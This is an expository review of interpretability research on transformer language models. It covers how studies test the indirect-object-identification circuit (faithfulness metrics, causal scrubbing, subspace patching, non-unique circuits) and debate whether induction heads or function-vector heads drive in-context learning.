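Tigges and colleagues examined Pythia models at up to 154 points across 300 billion tokens of training. They analysed the IOI mechanism in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out the 70-million-parameter model because it never learned the task. At the end of training they found a familiar arrangement in which induction heads and, in most of the models, duplicate-token heads feed S-inhibition heads, which steer name movers. Copy-suppression heads also contribute to the answer.

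Individual heads did not keep their roles throughout training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held steady. The researchers suggested that self-repair might be responsible but did not test this.

To check whether the procedure stayed the same through these changes, the researchers disrupted the heads responsible for each step and divided the effect by that of disrupting every earlier head that could influence the same target. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads together. It did not shift suddenly when heads changed roles. These results confirm the outline of the original account in a second family of models, though the researchers used only 70 IOI sentences and warned that results might differ on harder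 tasks.

Xu (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. Xu compared Pythia 1B with two other open models of about the same active size, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Xu picked out groups of heads by their attention patterns, replaced each group's output with its average, and counted how often the right name was still the model's most likely next token.

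| Model | Normal accuracy | Group whose removal did most harm | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | Previous-token heads | −82 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | S-inhibition heads | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | Name movers | −18 |

All three models choose between the names about equally well, scoring "Mary" above "John" on more than 99% of the sentences, but each depends most on a different kind of head. To check that the effects were specific to those heads, Xu ran ten trials, each removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, this lowered performance by 0.5 points on average, while removing the name movers lowered it by 18.

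Removing the five clearest name movers from Pythia 1B raised accuracy by 7 points, which seems to contradict the earlier study, but differences in method may explain much of the discrepancy. Tigges and colleagues counted a head as a name mover only if disrupting it also hurt performance, whereas Xu chose heads by where they attended, and a head can attend to "Mary" without contributing much to the answer. Xu's ablations also let later heads compensate. When Xu removed the name movers and the S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the average logit difference went from 4.00 to −0.47, so Pythia 1B does depend on these late heads as a group. Previous-token heads may also support many other computations, so the 82-point collapse could partly reflect general damage.

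The results suggest that the roles Wang and colleagues described recur more reliably than the balance between them. But each model in Xu's comparison came from a single training run, so nobody knows whether retraining the same model would produce the same balance.

Franco and colleagues traced IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through mGPT, a multilingual model. The model largely reused the same parts across languages, but the signals often differed. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, and more closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits.

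### Why the accuracy figures disagree

Researchers have reported very different IOI scores for GPT-2 small, from near-perfect to near-useless. The figures do not all measure the same thing.

| Source | Test sentences | What counts as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 from 15 templates | "Mary" scores above "John" | 99.3% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300 from 4 templates | The first word generated is "Mary" | 79.7% |
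| Xu | Not described for GPT-2 | "Mary" is the most likely next token | 13% |
| Xu | Not described for GPT-2 | "Mary" scores above "John" | 57% |

Most of the gap between 99.3% and 79.7% comes from the scoring rule and one choice of object. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let the model write a continuation and counted it as correct only if the first word was the right name. A continuation that starts with "the" or "his" fails, even if the model gives "Mary" a much higher probability than "John". There could be many such cases, since Wang and colleagues found that the right name received only 49% of the probability on average.

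GPT-2 small's accuracy depended heavily on the object being given. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used eight objects, and the model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which someone gives "the keys", compared with 7.5% of the sentences with the other seven. One plausible reason is that the model often continued with "the", since "the keys to the" is a common English phrase. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested a different explanation, based on an SAE dictionary entry that was active on these sentences and labelled as responding to cryptographic keys, but removing its contribution did not restore the right answers. On other random samples of sentences, the model scored up to 85.7% overall, but it still had trouble with "the keys" in all of them.

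Changing only the scoring rule greatly changes OLMoE's result. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.6% of sentences, but the right name is its most likely next token on only 58.6%, because other words often rank above both names.

Xu's 57% is barely better than guessing between the two names. The scoring rule cannot explain this low score, because the 99.3% uses the same criterion. Xu concluded that GPT-2 small does not solve the task, but other teams' results suggest that it does. Nainani and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.48 on ordinary sentences, close to the original 3.56, and Rai and colleagues reported accuracies of 98.8% and 99.6% for the two name orders. Xu's template is almost the same as the usual one, but Xu chose names that are single tokens in the other three models and describes no separate set-up for GPT-2. The low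 score is more likely due to an undescribed difference in the set-up than to a failure of the model.

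## Do the circuit's scores survive other tests, and is it the only circuit?

Differences in set-up change the circuit's score as well as the model's. Wang and colleagues reported that their 26 heads achieve 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, but they measured this using one particular way of running the circuit alone. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that such a test requires.

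| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons or SAE features | Heads |
| What to replace | A part's whole output (a node), what one part passes to another (an edge), or a complete path from input to output (a branch) | Whole outputs |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, or a value from another input | An average |
| Token positions | All, or only chosen ones | Chosen ones |
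| Direction | Disrupt a normal run, or repair a disrupted one | Disrupt |
| Where to act | On the circuit, or on everything outside it | Outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

### How far the 87% moves

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. This lets each head in the circuit receive the output of every earlier head in the circuit, even where the description includes no connection between them. Replacing values on individual connections is a stricter test of the description. When Miller and colleagues did this at the token positions specified in the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. They found this concerning because this version of the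 test is closest to what the original team claimed.

Other changes to the test also moved the score:

- Values taken from single three-name sentences gave lower scores than averages over such sentences, though the difference was statistically reliable only when replacing whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
- Averaging over more three-name sentences raised the score steadily. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.
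- Sentences that name John first scored higher than sentences that name Mary first.

The score even depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.5 for the model and 2.25 for the circuit, a score of 90%. Dividing first gives 75% for one sentence and 150% for the other, which average to 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues also tried dividing first, and got substantially higher scores.

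Dividing first gives a lot of weight to sentences on which the model barely prefers either name. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that sentence scores 20,000%. Such sentences probably produced the outliers that Miller and colleagues saw, some of which scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores on more typical sentences varied too, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers check the worst cases as well as the average.

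Some of these choices have a right answer. If researchers describe a circuit by its connections, they should test connections. But there is no single right replacement value, because the choice partly determines what task the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer whose workings they knew completely, because a compiler called Tracr had turned a short program into its weights. At each position, the transformer reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". A connection from the input gives its attention head the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing the value on this connection with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing it with zero removes the positions, so the connection looks essential.

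An earlier evaluation of three automated circuit searches treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one, although the searches replaced activations with values from other inputs or approximated doing so. All three seemed to miss part of that circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that was correct for the searches' type of ablation, and made all three search over connections, each recovered it perfectly.

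Likewise, Wang and colleagues' circuit only has to choose between "Mary" and "John", because replacing outputs outside the circuit with their averages over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name should come next. If those outputs were set to zero instead, the circuit would also need the parts that detect that a name is due. Replacement values can also push a model towards a wrong answer. In a task where the model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, values from a sentence about someone who plays another sport carry evidence for that sport. A published circuit in Pythia 2.8B scored 0% with such values, although guessing would score about 33%. The researchers who described that circuit wanted to find where the model recalls the sport and did not claim to have found the whole mechanism.

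### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues wrote in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that there had been little work on how well an interpretation explains the behaviour in question. According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis about a network implies that an experimenter can swap certain activations for others without changing the behaviour. The test makes those swaps at random and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

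Causal scrubbing replaces activations in a network with others that should leave the output unchanged if the researcher's hypothesis is right. For example, if the hypothesis is that one part signals only whether a number is even, the experimenter can replace its activation on the input 4 with its activation on 10. For parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, the replacement can come from any input. Ordinary ablation tests leave the circuit itself unchanged, whereas causal scrubbing also tests the researcher's claims about the parts inside it. Causal scrubbing treats each complete path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical. The path patching method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues is simpler because the researcher doesn't have to specify what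 each part does.

One member of the team that found the IOI circuit later tested it with causal scrubbing on 100 sentences. The more lenient version let the neurons pass on anything, as in the original study, but restricted the attention heads to the circuit's routes. It preserved 50% of the logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. A stricter version, which allowed only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, preserved 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points. With so much variation, the model must have preferred "John" on a good number of sentences.

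The researcher gave two reasons why these figures are so far below 87%. Substituting values from other sentences does more damage than substituting averages, and causal scrubbing restricts paths, whereas the original test restricted only heads. For example, the original test let a name mover use the output of the induction heads at the second "John" by any route, but scrubbing did not. The researcher's best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, but that many other paths matter and have no short description. The result lowered the researcher's opinion of the explanation but did not cast strong doubt on the paper's claims.

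### Statistical tests on six circuits

A score of 87% or 22% is hard to judge without knowing how other circuits would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built statistical tests for this purpose and applied them to six circuits. Tracr had compiled two of them. The other four came from trained transformers: an induction circuit in a two-layer model; the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation; the IOI circuit; and the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

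Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the inputs.
- **Independence.** After the experimenter removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path, which is presumably useless.

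Two looser comparisons test whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. In one, the random circuit comes from the rest of the model, and in the other it comes from the whole model.

| Test | Compiled circuits | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
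| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| More damage than a random circuit from the rest | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More damage than a random circuit from the whole model | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. Shi and colleagues list it as minimal in their main results but write in an appendix that it is not, with fewer than half its connections standing out from the random ones.

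The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit reproducing 99% of the model's logit difference on every sentence would fail, because it would score below the model every time. The IOI circuit did better than the model on 24% of inputs, the closest of the four to the ideal of half. The other three did so on 3% to 10%. However, a circuit can pass the equivalence and independence tests because there is too little data to show a significant departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure.

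The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model. Shi and colleagues also removed parts of the model by replacing their values with values from altered sentences. Oddly, removing the whole model this way did less damage than removing only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This did not happen when they used zeros instead, and they concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

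Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues' minimality result, because their test removed other heads first, whereas Shi and colleagues started from the intact circuit, where removing a backup connection has little effect.

### A patch that works through a dormant path

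The experiments so far have replaced whole heads or connections, but many researchers want to find the exact direction in the activations that carries a signal, such as the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. They can patch one direction at a time by copying the activation's value along that direction from another run and leaving the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even when the network does not normally use the direction.

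Their smallest example has three hidden units and copies its input to its output. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always zero.

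Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 5. The units hold (1, 0, 1) in one run and (5, 0, 5) in the other. The researcher patches along the direction that adds the first two units together:

1. The sum of the first two units is 1 in the original run and 5 in the other, so the patch must raise it by 4.
2. The patch raises each of the two units by 2, because it may not change the difference between them. The units now hold (3, 2, 1).
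3. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The network now behaves as if its input had changed, although the patch did not change the unit that carries the input. The difference between the runs came from the disconnected unit, and the effect on the output came from the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the opening names, and searched for a direction that would make the model answer as if the names were in the other order. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the desired effect. They searched at the final "to", in the neurons of layer 8 and in the residual stream after that layer. Both lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the layer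 8 neurons.

| What the researchers patched | Share of the logit difference removed | Predictions switched to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
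| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A patch that removes 100% of the logit difference leaves the two names tied on average. Patching all the neurons slightly helped the right answer, yet patching one direction within them removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues took out the part of the direction that cannot reach the output. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same change. They also derived a second residual-stream direction from the name movers' attention scores, without optimising for the answer, and patching it removed 111.5% of the logit difference.

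They expect such directions to be common. Each neuron layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activations have no effect on the output. They argue that almost any neuron layer between two communicating heads would contain a direction that seems to carry the message, but they find it implausible that all of those layers really carry it.

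Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about how the network works. They also argue that the test for an illusion would label the good direction in the three-unit network an illusion. Removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

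The calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues instead describe patching along the line it spans, which means scaling it back to length 1. With that change, the good direction gives units of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so it passes, but the bad direction also gives 5. The three-unit network is too small to show whether the test is fair. Makelov and colleagues call its distinction between faithful and dormant directions artificial, because rotating the hidden units swaps their roles. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix neurons with the residual stream.

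Wu and colleagues' objection to the measurements is stronger. The neuron direction switched only 4.2% of predictions, which they consider a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can remove half of a very small logit difference without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several parts usually contribute to the same signal, so three parts that each removed half of the difference would together reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and did not test it on others.

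Both teams' results support the most important part of the IOI account, Wang and colleagues' claim that a position signal reaches the name movers from the heads before them. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched about 70% of predictions, compared with 4% for the neurons. Searching within single heads of layer 8 switched none, although leaving out heads 8.6 and 8.10, two of the S-inhibition heads, hurt the search most. Wu and colleagues took this to suggest that the signal is spread over many heads. A head that supplies only part of the signal can score zero on this measure because changing that head alone doesn't switch the prediction.

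### More than one circuit for the same task

A circuit that passes its tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention, and several places in a network where the same algorithm fitted.

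*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied OR arrangements) searches for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. The researchers assign each of the model's roughly 32,500 connections a mask that switches it on or off, and adjust the masks by gradient descent. The objective rewards a circuit that does the task with few connections while the rest of the model fails at it. After finding one circuit, they repeat the search with a penalty for reusing its connections.

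On the IOI task this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both had 100% accuracy, but they shared only 96 connections, about twice the 46 expected from two random sets of those sizes. The team repeated the search 20 times, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

Those 11 connections reached over 90% accuracy on their own. Chen and colleagues then searched them for the smallest working subset and found three connections with an accuracy of 86.7%. The three form a chain from the input to the neurons of the first layer, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output.

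### Found in the model, or built by the search?

These accuracies come from an easy test. An answer counts as correct if the circuit scores "Mary" above "John" when every connection outside the circuit is set to zero. A search through that many masks could find combinations that give the right answer by a route the intact model never uses, much as a search for a direction can activate a dormant path.

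The three-connection circuit may be an example. Head 10.7 is the negative name mover that normally lowers the score for "Mary", the right answer. In the small circuit, nothing feeds its queries or keys, so it can't tell tokens apart and should spread its attention evenly. It would then lower the score of every word it attends to. Because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, it would lower the score for "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If this is how the circuit works, it solves the task by counting names.

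Chen and colleagues' comparisons also show that looser requirements produce more varied circuits. They repeated two existing searches with different random settings. For Edge Pruning, which also learns masks, they set the goal as either giving the right name or matching the model's probabilities for every possible next word. For ACDC, which tests connections one by one, they replaced each connection's value with either zero or a value from an altered sentence.

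| Search | Condition | Connections in every circuit | Connections in at least one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | Give the right name | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Edge Pruning | Match the full output | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| ACDC | Zeros | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC | Values from altered sentences | 174 | 608 | 29% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that circuits found by matching the full output only appear stable, because the search keeps connections unrelated to the task. It is at least as plausible that this stricter goal excludes solutions the model does not use. The circuits from the stricter searches still differed in about 70% of their connections, so easy scoring does not fully explain the non-uniqueness.

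The team argues that its circuits differ from backup heads because they are active while the model runs normally, but its removal tests make this hard to accept. Without the circuit of 1,158 connections, the model was right 46.2% of the time, about as good as guessing, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism at work in the intact model, it should have kept working. Either the 96 shared connections are vital to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

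The three-connection chain complicates the team's claim that no part is indispensable. When the researchers removed all three connections from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they barred the three from a new search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They found good circuits without the chain when they treated the two name orders as separate tasks, but when "Mary" always comes first, a circuit can succeed by always choosing the first name. In the full model, removing any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. Removing one connection is enough to break the chain, so the chain alone cannot explain why accuracy fell only after two were removed. This result needs an independent check.

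Chen and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions such as leaving out the model's rescaling steps, that large networks contain several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible subsets grows so fast with network size that some very different ones must add up to almost the same output. The proof does not show that the model relies on each of these circuits.

They still consider the circuits meaningful and causally relevant, but they describe each as "one valid realisation among many" and say nobody should call it *the* mechanism. Wang and colleagues' circuit is less open to the suspicion that it is an artefact of the search method, because they found their heads by disrupting routes in the intact model rather than by optimising a mask. But their tests did not rule out other circuits that would score as well.

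## Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Four of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit are induction heads, which help signal that "John" has already appeared. Eight months before that circuit was published, Olsson and colleagues had proposed a much larger role for such heads, offering "preliminary and indirect evidence" that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models.

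### How an induction head works

An induction head continues the pattern A B ... A with B. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", A is "cat" and B is "sat". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. At "sat", a previous-token head copies in the information that the word before it was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches the key at "sat", because that key now records "cat" as the preceding word.
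3. The induction head attends to "sat" and copies it into the output, which raises its score as the next word.

Induction heads follow the rule that if A was followed by B earlier in the text, B is likely to follow A again. The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random sequences. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raise that token's score. A head can meet this definition through more than one mechanism. They saw signs of an alternative in GPT-2, where an earlier head copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it.

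Exact repetition could not explain much in-context learning, so Olsson and colleagues' claim also covers "fuzzy" matching, in which the earlier A and B only resemble the later ones. In a 40-layer model, they found a head that passed the test on random tokens and also attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another head that passed the test could match types of phrase. Its prompt listed pairs such as a month and an animal, or a colour and a fruit, each followed by a number for the type of pair. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right type. These are single examples, and Olsson and colleagues rated them only as evidence that the claim is plausible.

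### The original evidence

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses. Many mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task and the model applies them to a new case. Olsson and colleagues meant the broader improvement in a model's predictions as a text goes on. They measured it as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

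"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the loss early in a text and the loss late in it grew abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, early in training. A gap of 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability late in a text that it does early on. Induction heads formed in the same window. The one-layer model, which cannot combine heads across layers, developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

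Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other, so the team also intervened on the models. They changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at one position with the key from the position before it, which lets a single head do induction. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. The team also ablated heads in small models and found that, in those without neurons, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads.

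"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models with neurons as strong and causal, but its evidence that they account for most of it as only medium. For full-scale models, the paper has no ablations and rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium and correlational.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also suggests that the abrupt change might mark the point where a model learns to combine heads across layers, which would allow induction and other mechanisms to form together. The 0.4-nat gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens stayed constant for the rest of training, but predictions at the 50th token kept improving, so maintaining the gap may have required additional mechanisms. The paper therefore presents its case as stronger for the moment of the change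 than for the end of training.

### What the simple account leaves out

*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) tested the two-head account with Redwood Research's method of swapping activations that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable. The network had two layers of eight heads and no neurons. The researchers chose two induction heads and one previous-token head, and measured only predictions after tokens where induction tends to help. Running the induction heads on a different text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. A hypothesis scores 100% if scrambling everything it calls irrelevant leaves the loss at 0.160, and 0% if the loss rises to 0.213.

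In the simple account, the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the words themselves, and their keys depend only on the previous-token head. The researchers tested these three claims separately and then together, and refined the account four times.

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
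| 2. Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unscrambled | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but treat three of those heads, in the queries, as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The third refinement scores highest partly because it places no constraints on how four heads behave. The researchers were dissatisfied with that lack of specificity, and the fourth refinement scores nearly as high while being more specific about what the heads do.

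The researchers asked some of the original team to guess the result beforehand, and the guesses were roughly right, so the 35% is less of a refutation than it may look. Olsson and colleagues had also written that induction heads could match on more than the preceding token. The simple account therefore describes the main route correctly but omits much of the information that determines where the heads attend. The test does not show how much in-context learning induction heads explain, because it covered one small model on tokens chosen to suit induction.

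### Removing the heads in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in larger models and measured the effect on few-shot accuracy. They scored every head in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

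In one of their tasks, the model had to label a letter sequence "Foo" if it followed a pattern, such as A B A B, and "Bar" if it was random. In another, it labelled pairs of words, with one label for a fruit followed by an animal and the other for a piece of furniture followed by a profession. They also tried leaving the heads in place and blocking only the heads' attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would score 50%.

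| Task | Full model | Top 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Induction attention blocked in top 3% | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| A B B B | 91.5% | 67.9% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

The top 1% is about ten of the model's 1,024 heads. The word-pair result supports fuzzy matching because Crosbie and Shutova made sure the model could not get the label by matching words in the new case to an example and copying that example's label. On ordinary language tasks, ablating the induction heads brought few-shot accuracy close to accuracy with no examples.

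### Function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about few-shot learning. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. For example, researchers can average the outputs of these heads over many prompts that pair words with their opposites. If they add the result to a run whose examples are useless, the model will often still give opposites.

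To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output on prompts with ten correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output at a time with its saved average, and measured how much the model's prediction of the right answer improved. They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. But the two scores are correlated, and a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the top induction heads could therefore also remove heads that matter because of their function vectors.

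Yin and Steinhardt first ablated induction heads without sparing those that were also top function-vector heads, and few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

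This control does not fully explain away Crosbie and Shutova's result. If a head does both jobs, sparing it credits its whole contribution to function vectors. The reverse control partly addresses this, since function-vector heads with low induction scores still mattered a great deal. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment suggests that the induction pattern itself matters, but in their prompts the blocking also stops a head from reading the labels, which would harm any head that needs them. The tasks also differ. "Foo" and "Bar" both appear in the prompt, so a head can copy the answer, while the opposite of a new word usually does not appear there.

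### Why the choice of measure changes the answer

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the effects of their ablations with the original loss-based score. By this measure, removing induction heads hurt in-context learning more than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models grew. Induction heads can therefore matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on which kind of in-context learning researchers measure.

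Olsson and colleagues analysed their models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter*. After the abrupt change in training, the models were better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Long texts repeat many names and phrases, so copying them improves the average loss at the 500th token, but it does little for a prompt that pairs words with their opposites.

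In models below 160 million parameters, neither kind of ablation affected the loss-based score significantly more than removing random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found a clear effect in their small models. The discrepancy could come from the different models, the different ablation methods, or Yin and Steinhardt's decision not to ablate heads that ranked highly on both scores.

Induction heads may still help few-shot learning develop during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening. Many of them began with high induction scores, but none of the heads that remained induction heads ever became strong function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is an intermediate step toward the later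 mechanism, but they have not tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

### A circuit with 189 heads

These studies measure the importance of groups of heads without tracing how a model gets from its examples to an answer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced this for one narrow task. Their prompts list up to twelve sentences, each followed by a label such as "foo" for a compliment and "bar" for a complaint, and end with a new sentence to label. In Qwen3-4B, an open model with 1,152 heads, they found these steps:

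1. At each label, about twenty heads in the middle layers write in the class of the sentence before it.
2. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads match the class of the new sentence against those records and copy the matching labels.
3. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label, which offsets the readers' bias towards recent examples.

The first two steps resemble the induction mechanism, except that they match on the class of a whole sentence instead of a single preceding word. Gao and Gao call the readers "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class", which fits the fuzzy version of the original claim. But the standard test on repeated random tokens is a poor way to identify these heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sixteen heads that scored highest on a standard induction measure kept some readers from attending to the labels, and ablating those sixteen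 heads improved the model's preference for the right label.

To see how many heads the circuit needs, Gao and Gao kept only the named heads at the end of the prompt and gave every other head there an output from a different prompt with the same two labels. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. These are the margins in nats, worked out from the changes they report:

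| Heads kept at the end of the prompt | Labels like "foo" and "bar" | Rare invented words |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say that their circuit does better than the intact model when it has 189 heads, about 16% of the total. The faithfulness standard that Wang and colleagues set for the IOI circuit counts overshooting as a failure too. On the first kind of label, the 189-head circuit is 0.89 away from the model, farther than a circuit with no heads, which is 0.69 away. The circuit overshoots because many of the heads it leaves out hold down the full model's performance. The match is much closer when the labels are meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", but Gao and Gao used this kind of prompt to find the last 110 heads. On these prompts, the part of the margin that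 follows the examples was 2.87 in the full model and 0.16 lower in the circuit.

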